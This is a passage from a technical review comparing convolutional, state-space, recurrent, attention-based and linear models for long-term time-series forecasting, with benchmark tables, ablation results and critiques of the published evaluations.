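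How the model handles multiple series matters more than kernel size. When Luo and Wang merged all series at the input, the average MSE on Electricity rose from 0.156 to 0.441. Removing only the MLP that combines series raised the error from 0.156 to 0.163 on Electricity and from 0.224 to 0.241 on Weather, so some exchange between series was useful in this design.

Their main comparison covers all the recent convolutional models. The linear column shows the better of DLinear and RLinear.

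| Average MSE | ModernTCN | PatchTST | Linear | MICN | TimesNet | SCINet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.182 | 0.192 | 0.195 |
| Traffic | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.434 | 0.535 | 0.620 | 0.587 |
| Weather | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.259 | 0.287 |
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.413 | 0.408 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.460 |
| ETTh2 | 0.322 | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.385 | 0.414 | 0.371 |
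| Exchange | 0.302 | 0.387 | 0.297 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.435 |

Luo and Wang report that ModernTCN's MSE is 27.4 per cent lower than that of earlier convolutional models. This probably overstates the gain over TimesNet. They say they tried several window lengths for each competitor, but the TimesNet scores they report match those in its original paper, which used 96-step windows. ModernTCN's results still show that a model without attention can match PatchTST. Its lead over linear models is 7 to 9 per cent on the first three datasets in the table and close to zero on the last three. On Electricity, Toner and Darlow's closed-form regression narrows the gap, with an average MSE of 0.160.

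### Results from 2025 and 2026

Akacik and Hoogendoorn (2025), in *ModernTCN Revisited*, corrected problems with data loading, validation and evaluation in the usual experimental set-up and found that performance claims are sensitive to these details. They also report that ModernTCN has a smaller effective receptive field than models with global convolutions, a line of research the original ModernTCN paper overlooked.

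Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ACFormer*, compared models with 96-step windows. Their own model compresses each series with convolutions and then applies attention between series. These are average MSEs over the four horizons:

| | ACFormer | ModernTCN | TimesNet | iTransformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.167 | 0.174 | 0.201 | 0.178 | 0.212 |
| Solar | 0.228 | 0.244 | 0.278 | 0.237 | 0.335 |
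| Traffic | 0.468 | 0.476 | 0.654 | 0.441 | 0.646 |
| ETTh1 | 0.447 | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.458 |
| ETTm1 | 0.378 | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.389 | 0.396 |

With this short window, ModernTCN is much more accurate than DLinear on the datasets with many series but less accurate on three of the four ETT datasets. But some of the competitors' errors look too high. The same table gives PatchTST an average error of 0.698 on Traffic, while the iTransformer paper reports 0.481 with the same 96-step window.

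Lee and colleagues also argue that convolutions capture fast fluctuations that linear layers miss. They trained small networks to compress a wave with added noise and then output only the noise. The MSE was 0.231 when both halves of the network were convolutional and 0.695 when both were linear. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because independent noise in the past contains no information about the future. The linear network's high error may also come from the compression. Independent noise has no structure that a linear layer can exploit, so compressing the input to 30 per cent of its length would leave an error of about 0.7.

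Even in ModernTCN, much of the useful computation may happen outside the convolution over time. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) measured how much each part of a three-block ModernTCN contributed to features that indicate volatility in ETTm1. The convolution over time contributed most in the first block, but its contribution was negative in the next two. Its total over the three blocks was −3.1 points on the paper's scale, compared with +15.8 for the MLPs.

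## What do state-space and recurrent models offer?

A recurrent model keeps a running summary of its input, called its state, which can in principle carry information from any earlier step, whereas a convolution is limited to its receptive field. A state-space model is a recurrent model with a linear update. Its computation grows only in proportion to sequence length, unlike that of full attention. However, researchers have mostly tested these forecasters on windows of 96 steps, which are too short for long memory or computational savings to matter much.

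### The recurrence and its memory

At each step the model updates its state h and computes an output y from it:

h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

y_t = C·h_t

A determines how much of the old state remains, B determines how the new value enters the state, and C determines how the state becomes an output. In the simplest case, the state is one number and B = C = 1. Each step then adds the input to the state, and a fraction A^k of that input remains after k steps. With A = 0.99, an input's influence halves in about 69 steps.

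| A | Steps to halve | Left after 96 steps | After 336 | After 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.004% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 38% | 3% | 0.07% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 91% | 71% | 49% |

A state of two numbers can also follow a cycle. If A rotates the state by 15 degrees every hour, the state returns to its starting point after 24 hours. In general, the eigenvalues of A correspond to the characteristic roots of a linear forecaster. An eigenvalue's magnitude sets how fast the memory fades, and its angle sets the period.

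Substituting the update into itself removes the state from the formula:

y_t = CB·x_t + CAB·x_(t−1) + CA²B·x_(t−2) + …

The recurrence can also be computed as a convolution with a filter as long as the window, L steps. For A = 0.99, the filter weights start at 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The recurrence needs one update of fixed size per step, and the updates must run in order. The convolution uses the fast Fourier transform to process all steps at once in about L·log L operations, which suits GPUs better during training.

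If A, B and C are fixed in a state-space layer, every output is a fixed weighted sum of past inputs, which a linear layer with the same window can also compute. Any advantage over a linear layer must come from having fewer weights to learn, from nonlinear functions between layers, or from letting A, B and C depend on the input.

Many papers start from continuous time, with h′(t) = A·h(t) + B·x(t). Holding the input constant for a step of length Δ and solving the equation gives the matrices for the recurrence:

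Ā = exp(ΔA)

B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹·(exp(ΔA) − I)·ΔB

If A = −0.01 per hour, Ā is 0.99 for hourly data and 0.9975 for readings every 15 minutes (Δ = 0.25 hours). In both cases, the memory halves in about 69 hours.

### From exponential smoothing to Mamba

Statisticians used state-space models long before neural networks did. Exponential smoothing, for example, keeps an estimate of the current level and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

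h_t = (1 − α)·h_(t−1) + α·x_t

With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 10, customer A's window of 10, 14, 12, 16 gives the levels 10, 12, 12 and 14, so the forecast for every future hour is 14. Zhang, Saab and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* that ARIMA models also have a state-space form. In a classical model, the statistician chooses components such as level, trend and season, and estimates a few parameters. A deep state-space model runs many recurrences side by side, stacks them in layers and learns A, B and C by gradient descent.

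Learning A without constraints works badly. S4, the structured state space sequence model, starts A from a formula called HiPPO, which makes the state hold the coefficients of polynomials that approximate the input's history. A few dozen numbers can then describe a long past in outline. S4 also restricts A to matrices for which the long filter is cheap to compute. Its successor S5 replaced the convolution with a parallel scan, according to Wu, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *UmambaTSF*. The scan relies on the fact that two updates merge into one of the same form:

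h_2 = A_2·(A_1·h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)·h_0 + (A_2b_1 + b_2), where b_t = B_t·x_t

The computer merges neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then pairs of pairs, so 96 steps take 7 rounds and 720 steps take 10.

Mamba, a later model, computes B, C and Δ from each token. With A = −0.01 and B = 1, a Δ of 0.01 leaves the state almost unchanged and gives the new token a weight of 0.01. A Δ of 300 keeps 5 per cent of the old state and gives the new token a weight of 95. The model can therefore learn to skip a faulty reading, or to discard its state when a factory shuts down. No single filter describes the model, so it can't run as a convolution and uses a parallel scan instead. A Mamba block puts a short convolution before the scan and a multiplicative gate after it.

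It is unclear how often forecasting needs input-dependent updates. *MambaSL* (2026), a paper on time-series classification, observes that time series often behave as if one fixed linear rule generated them, and treats input dependence as an option to tune. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) likewise keeps a static transition matrix in its version of Mamba, to stabilize training on noisy returns.

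### SpaceTime stores past values directly

Zhang, Saab and colleagues prove that S4 and related models cannot exactly represent a noiseless autoregressive process, in which each value is a weighted sum of the last p values. Representing such a process requires a filter whose weights are all zero after p steps, which repeated multiplication by exp(ΔA) can't produce. Their model, SpaceTime, uses a companion matrix for A. In its simplest form, this matrix shifts the stored values by one place at each step and drops the oldest.

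After customer A's window, the state is (16, 12, 14, 10). C = (0, 2, 0, −1) holds the same weights as the linear model that solved this example, and gives 14 as the next value. Feeding that back gives the state (14, 16, 12, 14) and the correct second forecast, 18. SpaceTime's last layer works similarly, with an extra learned matrix K that predicts the layer's own next input. The state h steps ahead is then (A + BK)^h times the last state. The layer does iterated forecasting internally, and the number of weights doesn't grow with the horizon.

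In single-series forecasts on the four ETT datasets, SpaceTime had a lower MSE than NLinear in 11 of 16 settings, tied in three and lost in two. Its average MSE was 7 per cent lower (0.094 against 0.102), and about three quarters of that difference came from ETTh2. S4 averaged 0.389, but its MSE on ETTh1 fell from 0.825 at T = 336 to 0.190 at T = 720. A longer horizon should not be so much easier to forecast, so poor training may explain part of S4's result.

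SpaceTime also still outperformed NLinear at horizons up to 1,920 hours. It took 66 seconds for each pass through the ETTh1 training data, compared with 49 for S4 and 336 for an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

### S-Mamba scans the variables, not the time steps

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2024) introduced S-Mamba in *Is Mamba Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* The model keeps iTransformer's whole-series tokens and its MLP over time, but replaces the attention between series with two Mamba scans over the list of variables, one in each direction, and adds their outputs. The computation in these scans therefore grows linearly with the number of variables, not with the length of the window.

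Wang, Kong and colleagues tested S-Mamba on 13 datasets with L = 96. Its MSE, averaged over the horizons, was 0.414 on Traffic and 0.170 on Electricity, compared with 0.428 and 0.178 for iTransformer. It was slightly worse than iTransformer on Solar and Exchange and about equal on most of the ETT datasets. They also tested versions of S-Mamba with some components replaced, and the table gives the MSE of each at T = 96.

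| | Traffic | Weather | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba | 0.382 | 0.165 | 0.205 |
| Attention across variables (iTransformer) | 0.395 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Nothing across variables | 0.437 | 0.183 | 0.228 |
| One-way Mamba in place of the MLP over time | 0.488 | 0.161 | 0.213 |

On Traffic, three quarters of the benefit comes from exchanging information between series, and the rest comes from using Mamba instead of attention to do so. Using Mamba for the time dimension as well made forecasts much worse on Traffic and slightly better on Weather. This comparison isn't a clean test of reading a series in order, because the first linear layer has already mixed the time steps.

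Ahamed and Cheng (2024) report in *TimeMachine* that Mamba hardly matched transformers in their experiments when the tokens were time steps or patches. TimeMachine instead compresses each window to two shorter lengths and runs two Mambas on each version. When a dataset has many series, all four Mambas scan across the series. When it has few, the model processes each series separately, and one Mamba in each pair scans the compressed values while the other treats them as a single token.

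*ms-Mamba* (Karadag, Dino and Kalkan, 2025) builds on S-Mamba by averaging the outputs of several Mamba blocks with different step sizes, aiming to capture several time scales. If one block multiplies its state by 0.99, blocks with steps 2, 4 and 8 times as long multiply theirs by about 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92. However, the embedding turns each series' window into one vector before the scan, so the scan appears to run over variables, as in S-Mamba. The step sizes would then control how far information travels down the list of variables, not how far back in time the model looks.

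ms-Mamba's average MSE was 0.402 on Traffic and 0.229 on Solar, compared with S-Mamba's 0.414 and 0.240. Karadag and colleagues say that it achieves this with fewer parameters, less memory and fewer operations, which is true on ETTh2 and Solar. On Traffic, it took about three times as many parameters and operations at most horizons. Their memory figures equal four bytes per parameter, so they measure the size of the stored weights, not the GPU memory that training requires.

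*DMamba* (2026) argues that single-Mamba models do poorly on drifting data such as ETT because smooth trends and fast fluctuations share one state, so it separates the two. *AdaMamba* (2026) makes the state update depend on frequencies in the data. Its MSE on ILI was 1.675, against 1.892 for the best model it was compared with, but PatchTST's published average with a 104-week window is lower, at 1.539.

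### The order of the variables

Customers in a dataset have no natural order, unlike time steps, so it helps that attention across variables ignores the order of its tokens. A one-way scan depends on that order, since the first variable receives nothing from the others. With 321 customers, information from the first passes through 320 updates to reach the last, and with A = 0.99 only 4 per cent of it would remain. Scanning in both directions lets every variable receive information from every other, but distant ones are still many updates apart.

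Wang, Kong and colleagues expected S-Mamba to be biased towards nearby variables at the start of training and tested whether the bias persisted. They divided the Electricity series into periodic and aperiodic groups, moved the aperiodic group to the middle or end of the variable list, and retrained the model. Its error barely changed. The test is limited because it covers one dataset, includes no random shuffles and lets the model adapt to each new order.

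In *MambaTS*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to learn the order of the variables, which they consider essential. They cut each series into patches and line up the first patch of every series, then the second patch of every series, and so on. They prove that if the causal links between variables form no loops, some order places every cause before its effects, so one scan can pass on all the dependencies. For example, an upstream river gauge would come before a downstream one. The proof doesn't cover loops, such as two roads that congest each other.

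MambaTS shuffles the variables during training and estimates a penalty for placing each variable directly after each of the others. It then searches for the order with the lowest total penalty. It also removes the short convolution from the Mamba block, because adjacent variables may be unrelated.

*Sequential Order-Robust Mamba for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) adds a regularisation term that compares two embeddings of the same variables. When the model was trained with this term, changing the variable order made little difference on five datasets. Fixing the orders used for the two embeddings gave better forecasts than shuffling them at random, especially with many variables.

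### xLSTM and StateFlow

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has had input-dependent updates since the 1990s:

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·z_t

Here c is the memory, z is the new content, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. The gates depend on the previous output as well as the current input, so the steps can't run in parallel. *Benchmarking Transformer and xLSTM for Time-Series Forecasting of Heat Consumption* (2026) lists two further weaknesses, limited storage and an inability to revise earlier storage decisions.

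The extended LSTM (xLSTM) addresses these problems with two kinds of block. The first, sLSTM, uses an exponential input gate and divides the memory by the running total of the gate values. Suppose ten earlier values, each with a gate of 1, average 5. A new value of 15 with a gate of 1 moves the average only to 5.9, but a gate of e³ ≈ 20 moves it to 11.7. The second block, mLSTM, stores keys and values in a matrix, which *EMTSF* (2025) credits with a much larger memory capacity. *xLSTMTime* (2024) applies both blocks to long-horizon forecasting. *EMTSF* argues that exponential gating suits forecasting because recent values matter most in the short term, but plain exponential smoothing also favours recent values.

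Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlocking the Power of LSTM for Long Term Time Series Forecasting* that short memory is the obstacle to using sLSTM directly. Their model, P-sLSTM, processes each variable separately and reads the series in patches. With 16-step patches, a 336-step window takes 21 updates instead of 336. If each update kept 90 per cent of the memory, 11 per cent of the oldest patch's contribution would survive, but almost nothing would survive if the model read one step at a time. Other recurrent forecasters also shorten the path through the sequence. *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025) describes one that iterates over segments and another, TPGN, that has separate branches for long-term cycles and short-term patterns.

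Gharwi, Dai and Shu (2026), in *StateFlow*, give a recurrent network a second state that tracks its own errors. At each step of the window, StateFlow works as follows:

1. The main state h updates from the new value, the previous h and the error state e.
2. A linear layer predicts the next value from h.
3. The difference between the actual next value and this prediction updates e.

Exponential smoothing also uses one-step errors to correct its state: h_t = h_(t−1) + α·(x_t − h_(t−1)). StateFlow makes this correction nonlinear and keeps a separate record of it. Gharwi and colleagues first train the network on one-step predictions, then freeze it and train a decoder for the whole horizon.

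The decoder receives the states from every step, not only the last. With L = 96, it compresses them into 2,208 numbers, which one linear layer maps to the forecast. That layer holds about 99 per cent of the model's roughly 750,000 weights (averaged over the four horizons), while the recurrent part has 1,922. *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed-size states can discard information that becomes useful later. Giving the decoder every state avoids this problem, but it also means that the recurrence doesn't have to remember the start of the window, so good results are only weak evidence about its memory.

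Gharwi and colleagues replaced StateFlow's recurrent network with an LSTM, keeping the normalisation, decoder and training method. The average MSE on the four ETT datasets rose only from 0.364 to 0.374. RLinear, the linear model with instance normalisation, averages 0.380 with the same 96-step window, so more of StateFlow's gain over RLinear comes from the error state than from recurrence in general. That gain is about 4 per cent and was measured with a single random seed.

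### Accuracy, window length and cost

The table compares MSEs at T = 192, with 96-step windows for all models.

| | S-Mamba | TimeMachine | ms-Mamba | StateFlow | iTransformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.540 | 0.417 | 0.598 |
| Electricity | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.196 |
| Weather | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.213 | 0.208 | 0.221 | 0.237 |
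| ETTh1 | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.438 | 0.415 | 0.441 | 0.437 |
| ETTm1 | 0.376 | 0.357 | 0.372 | 0.351 | 0.377 | 0.380 |

The models that scan across variables do best on Traffic, and those that treat each ETT series separately do best on ETT. iTransformer and PatchTST divide the same way, so the split probably reflects how models handle variables more than whether they use a scan or attention.

Only a few results cover longer windows. With L = 336, TimeMachine's average MSE on Traffic is 0.386, below PatchTST's 0.396 and DLinear's 0.434. On Electricity it is 0.169, above PatchTST's 0.162 and DLinear's 0.166. Ahamed and Cheng say longer windows markedly improve results on most datasets, but on Electricity at T = 192, TimeMachine's MSE was 0.158 with a 96-step window and 0.160 with 336 or 720 steps.

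How much computation a scan saves over attention depends on the number of tokens. Comparing all pairs of PatchTST's 42 patches already takes little computation, and attention across the seven variables of an ETT dataset needs only 49 comparisons. Across the variables of Traffic, attention needs 743,044 comparisons, while a scan in both directions needs 1,724 updates, although one update takes more arithmetic than one comparison. The difference is greatest when tokens cover both time and variables, as in MambaTS. For the 6,741 segments that Crossformer cuts from the Electricity data, one scan would take 6,741 updates, while full attention would take 45 million comparisons.

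A scan could also make better use of a long history, but there is little evidence that it does so in forecasting. When Wang, Kong and colleagues lengthened the input window from 96 to 720 steps, both S-Mamba and iTransformer improved. They attribute the improvement mainly to the MLP that the two models share. They also inserted a Mamba block between the encoder and decoder of three older transformers, including Informer. This usually lowered the error at a given window length, but longer windows still did not consistently improve the forecasts.

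## How much does attention contribute to the forecasts?

Transformers such as PatchTST and iTransformer also contain linear layers and MLPs, so their accuracy alone doesn't show how much attention contributes. Zeng and colleagues replaced Informer's attention with linear layers, which usually lowered its error. In later experiments on newer transformers, PatchTST forecast about as well without attention between patches, but attention between series seems to matter more.

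Attention both moves information between tokens and adapts its weights to each input window. Several experiments below are meant to separate these effects.

### Replacing the attention weights

Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, trained PatchTST and iTransformer with four substitutes for the attention matrix. In the table, v_j is the value vector of token j and N is the number of tokens.

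| Substitute | Attention output for token i | Do tokens exchange information? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Identity | v_i | No |
| Average | (1/N)·Σ_j v_j | Yes, with equal weights |
| Fixed learned | Σ_j w_ij·v_j | Yes, with the same weights for every window |

With zero or identity attention weights, PatchTST combines information from different patches only in its final linear layer, and iTransformer forecasts each variable independently. The next table gives some of the MSEs. Liang and colleagues tested Timer, a pretrained forecaster, in the same way.

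| MSE | Attention | Zero | Identity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh1, T = 96 | 0.404 | 0.384 | 0.381 | 0.392 |
| PatchTST, ETTh1, T = 720 | 0.559 | 0.467 | 0.459 | 0.521 |
| PatchTST, ETTm2, T = 96 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| PatchTST, Weather, T = 96 | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| Timer, Electricity | 0.133 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.135 |
| Timer, Traffic | 0.350 | 0.394 | 0.397 | 0.358 |

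On the four ETT datasets and Weather, PatchTST had lower error with identity weights than with attention in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other, with an average reduction of about 5 per cent. Some of this gain probably reflects poor tuning of the attention baseline. In another experiment in the same paper, apparently also at T = 96, PatchTST with attention had errors of 0.383 on ETTh1 and 0.277 on ETTh2, compared with 0.404 and 0.306 in this comparison.

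Electricity and Traffic are exceptions. Setting attention to zero slightly raised the error on both, but using average or fixed learned weights did not. Timer shows the same pattern more clearly. Its error rises by 13 to 17 per cent when tokens can't exchange information, but by only about 2 per cent when every token gets the same weight. On these datasets, letting tokens exchange information reduces the error, but the choice of weights has little effect.

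The paper's tables for iTransformer repeat the PatchTST results digit for digit, including the standard deviations. This must be a mistake, and it makes the paper's evidence on iTransformer weaker than it looks. The original iTransformer paper has better evidence on attention between series. In its ablation, removing attention raised the error on Traffic by about 8 per cent.

A second study of PatchTST, *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, found that training the model without attention raised its average MSE over eight datasets by 2.0 per cent, and its MSE on any single dataset by at most 5.4 per cent. The two studies disagree on whether removing attention helps or hurts accuracy, but both found a small effect.

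### Disturbing a trained model

Liang and colleagues also disturbed the attention weights of models that they had already trained:

A = (1 − α)·softmax(scores + noise) + α/N

Raising α from 0 to 1 gradually turns the attention weights into a plain average, and the noise scrambles them. Neither changed the error much, even at full strength, but similar disturbances to the MLPs raised it substantially.

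In the *Tokenization and Architecture* experiments, setting the attention output of a trained PatchTST to zero raised the average MSE by 14.4 per cent, and zeroing the MLPs raised it by 35.1 per cent. Much of the 14.4 per cent increase may come from the sudden change, because the later layers were trained with attention's output. When the model is trained without attention from the start, most of the increase disappears.

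Liang and colleagues also tested PatchTST with longer patches. A 336-step window divides into 21 non-overlapping patches of 16 steps, but a single patch of 336 steps produces only one token, so attention cannot relate different parts of the window to each other. PatchTST's error hardly changed as the patches grew, even when one patch covered the whole input.

They also set the positional encodings of two trained models to zero. The accuracy of a vision transformer, which classifies images by applying attention to square patches, fell from 89.8 to 32.4 per cent, while PatchTST's MSE stayed at 0.142. This suggests that PatchTST's attention layers make little use of position. The model as a whole can still use the order of the patches, because its final linear layer has separate weights for each patch position.

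### Three possible explanations

There are at least three reasons why attention might contribute so little, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The data don't need weights that depend on the input | Fixed weights do as well on these data, however good the training is. Attention helps on other data. |
| Training fails to find good weights | The same model improves with a better training method or less noise. |
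| The embedding hides the patterns that attention should compare | The same attention helps more with a better embedding. |

### Do the data need it?

Some evidence suggests that forecasting the standard benchmarks doesn't require attention. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) argues that forecasting benchmarks consist mainly of series with strong, persistent cycles. The linear models show that fixed weights are enough to continue such cycles. *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* (Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi, 2025) concludes that benchmark performance comes mainly from dependence within each series, which would leave little for attention between series to add.

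If this were the only reason, PatchTST's attention should work on data that do need input-dependent weights. To test this, Liang and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which each series is a sine wave with a little noise and a triangular pulse every 80 steps. A state machine sets the height of each pulse. Its next state depends only on the current one, and some transitions are certain. To forecast the next pulse, a model should find the latest pulse, read its height and apply the rule. The pulses fall in different patches in different windows, so no fixed set of weights always picks out the latest one.

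PatchTST did not learn the rule. Only 4 or 5 of the 21 patches in a window contain part of a pulse, and these received almost the same attention as the rest. When the state was 2, the model often forecast a pulse closer to 1. In the paper's main example, the latest pulse had a state of 0, so it had no height and was not visible in its patch. But the attention weights over many windows also failed to favor the patches with pulses.

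So a task that doesn't need attention can explain the benchmark results, but not this one. Liang and colleagues don't report whether an MLP, another embedding or another training method solves the task, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the other two explanations applies.

### Does training miss good weights?

Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *SAMformer*, tested training on a task with a known solution. They generated random inputs X for seven variables and made the target a fixed linear function of them plus noise. Their model has one layer of attention across the variables:

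f(X) = (X + A(X)·X·W_V·W_O)·W

If the value matrix W_V is zero, the attention term vanishes and the model is linear, so it can represent the correct answer. The model still overfitted badly under ordinary training. Freezing the attention weights at their random starting values gave better results, which suggests that training the attention caused much of the overfitting.

Ilbert and colleagues found that training had ended in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Their remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights ω:

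min over ω of [ max over ‖ε‖ < ρ of loss(ω + ε) ]

At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. With SAM, the same transformer reached the correct solution.

On eight benchmark datasets with L = 512, SAM lowered the transformer's MSE by 17 per cent on average. On ETTh1 at T = 96, the MSE fell from 0.509 to 0.381. This is good evidence that training was part of the problem, but not that attention is useful once training works. SAM also improved TSMixer, an MLP model, by about 10 per cent. SAMformer's average MSE on Electricity is 0.181, higher than the 0.160 of Toner and Darlow's closed-form linear regression. On ETTh1 at T = 720, however, SAMformer does better than the normalised regression (0.427 against 0.460).

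The direct evidence on SAMformer's attention is contradictory. Ilbert and colleagues report that SAMformer's MSE was 12 per cent lower with learned attention than with identity weights. But the identity version's results varied far more between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.074 on ETTh1 at T = 192, compared with 0.002 for SAMformer, so unstable training may account for part of the gap. When Liang and colleagues replaced SAMformer's attention, the root mean squared error changed by about 2 per cent at most.

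Two theoretical papers suggest that transformers can represent good weights but have difficulty learning them. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series Forecasting* proves that some transformers can fit an autoregressive model to the series they receive as input. Such a transformer could solve the earlier example in which half the series follow a weight of 0.9 and half a weight of −0.9. But the proof only shows that suitable transformer weights exist, not that training produces them. *Curse of Attention* (2024) analyses the training of a simplified attention network and concludes that the softmax scores of some important features unavoidably end up low. The network has trouble when consecutive values have opposite signs, a pattern that a linear network with a residual connection learns easily.

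### Does the embedding hide the patterns?

Liang and colleagues themselves blame the embedding. In a language model, the embedding gives each word its own learned vector, which can carry information about the word's meaning. PatchTST's embedding is a linear map from 16 values to 128 numbers. The queries and keys are linear maps too, so without positional encodings and constant terms, the first layer's score for patches x_i and x_j reduces to

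score = x_iᵀ·M·x_j

for some learned matrix M. For a given x_i, this score is linear in x_j, so a patch and its mirror image get opposite scores. The first layer can look for a rise or a fall, but it can't pick out every patch with a large swing in either direction.

Measurements in the *Tokenization and Architecture* study fit this account. A linear classifier using PatchTST's embeddings could tell with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy whether a patch rose or fell. For volatility and two other nonlinear features, it identified the correct quarter of the range only 28 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In the first layer, attention raised accuracy on these three features by 6 percentage points, and the MLP raised it by 20.

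But the later layers receive tokens that the first MLP has already processed, and attention in those layers still adds little. Adding layers to PatchTST and iTransformer didn't help much either. Vision transformers also start from a linear embedding, but their later layers do use attention. Liang and colleagues tested this in an eight-layer vision transformer by replacing attention with averaging. Accuracy fell by 8 points when they replaced it in the first four layers and by 46 points when they replaced it in the last four.

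In the one available test, better embeddings did not make attention more useful, although they were expected to. On Weather at T = 96, PatchTST with an MLP embedding scored 0.154 with attention and 0.155 with averaging. With a residual embedding, the scores were 0.158 and 0.155. Liang and colleagues accept that the linear embedding is not the only reason attention adds little. They also found that freezing the embedding at its random starting values did not change accuracy. This is weak evidence against linear embeddings, because a random map from 16 values to 128 numbers normally preserves all the information in the patch.

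For iTransformer, Zhang, Du and colleagues, in *EMAformer*, blame unstable relationships between series and add extra embeddings to compensate.

### Where attention does help

Attention contributes more in iTransformer than in PatchTST. In the *Tokenization and Architecture* experiments, zeroing attention in a trained iTransformer reduced accuracy about 1.3 times as much as zeroing its MLPs. In PatchTST, the ratio was 0.45. This fits iTransformer's design, in which only attention exchanges information between series. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two models used different window lengths.

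In *Are Self-Attentions Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced PatchTST's self-attention with a linear layer and used non-overlapping patches. This left its MSE on ETTm1 unchanged at T = 96 and lowered it by up to 2 per cent at longer horizons. Their own model, CATS, uses cross-attention instead of self-attention. Each future patch has a learned query that attends to the past patches. All future patches share the remaining weights, so CATS has about 355,000 parameters on ETTh1 at T = 96 and only 624 more at T = 720.

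Restoring self-attention to CATS made its forecasts less accurate. At T = 720, using it in place of two of the three cross-attention layers raised the MSE from 0.194 to 0.210 on Electricity and from 0.400 to 0.442 on ETTm1. Cross-attention is the model's only access to the past, so CATS clearly needs it, but fixed weights might work as well as learned attention. In a synthetic test on a series with a 24-step cycle, CATS learned to attend to patches 24 steps apart. Those weights depend only on the distance between patches, so a fixed table could store them.

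The clearest cases where a transformer beats simpler models come from synthetic data. *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting* compares four models on ten series with 20 features each, 2,500 training steps and a ten-step window. The transformer alternates attention over time with attention across series. The simpler models include lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The scores are correlations with the best possible forecast in the least noisy setting.

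| What predicts the target | Lasso | Boosting | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same series, now | 0.995 | 0.892 | 0.435 | 0.693 |
| The same series, one step ago | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.438 | 0.734 |
| Other series, now | 0.435 | 0.214 | 0.419 | 0.589 |
| Other series, one step ago | 0.460 | 0.221 | 0.433 | 0.029 |

The transformer was the best model when the useful information was in other series at the same time step, but it failed almost completely when that information was in other series one step earlier. It was also the only model to detect an interaction between two features, where the sign of one determines the effect of the other. Attention probably contributed little to that result, because both features are in the same token and the transformer's MLPs can combine them without attention.

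Another test in this study gives direct evidence that noise can stop training from finding good attention weights. It compared learned attention with attention fixed to the correct pattern, on data where only the previous step was predictive. With very little signal (a correlation of 0.03 between the target and the best forecast), learned attention scored 0.071 and the fixed pattern scored 0.200. With a correlation of 0.1, the scores were 0.455 and 0.469, so training had nearly found the pattern. In the noisiest case, with a correlation of 0.015, dropping all weights below a tenth of the largest in each row raised the score slightly, from 0.017 to 0.025. Because the best weights in this test are the same for every window, the results don't show that forecasts need weights that depend on the input.

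## Does any family win under equal conditions?

Most of the scores so far come from papers that introduce a new model, and these papers differ in window length, inputs and tuning effort. Several groups have since retrained the leading models under the same conditions. No family is best on every dataset in these tests. Nonlinear models clearly beat linear ones on some datasets, notably Traffic, but well-configured MLPs, convolutional networks and transformers usually score within a few per cent of each other.

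### Tuning every model with the same effort

For *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), Brigato, Morand and colleagues selected the five leading models from a public benchmark library: DLinear, the MLP model TimeMixer, and the transformers PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer. PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer each had the lowest MSE in more than 80 per cent of the settings in the paper that introduced it.

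For each model, the researchers tried up to 40 combinations of window length, learning rate, depth and width. They chose the combination with the lowest validation error and used it to train the model with three random seeds. In all, they trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets, seven of them standard and seven larger and less common. The table gives the MSE for seven of the datasets, averaged over seeds and horizons, and the average rank over all 14.

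| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer | TimeMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.425 | 0.429 |
| ETTh2 | 0.485 | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.374 |
| Weather | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.224 | 0.231 |
| AustraliaRainfall | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.853 |
| KDDCup2018 (air quality) | 0.997 | 1.086 | 1.088 | 1.045 | 1.035 |
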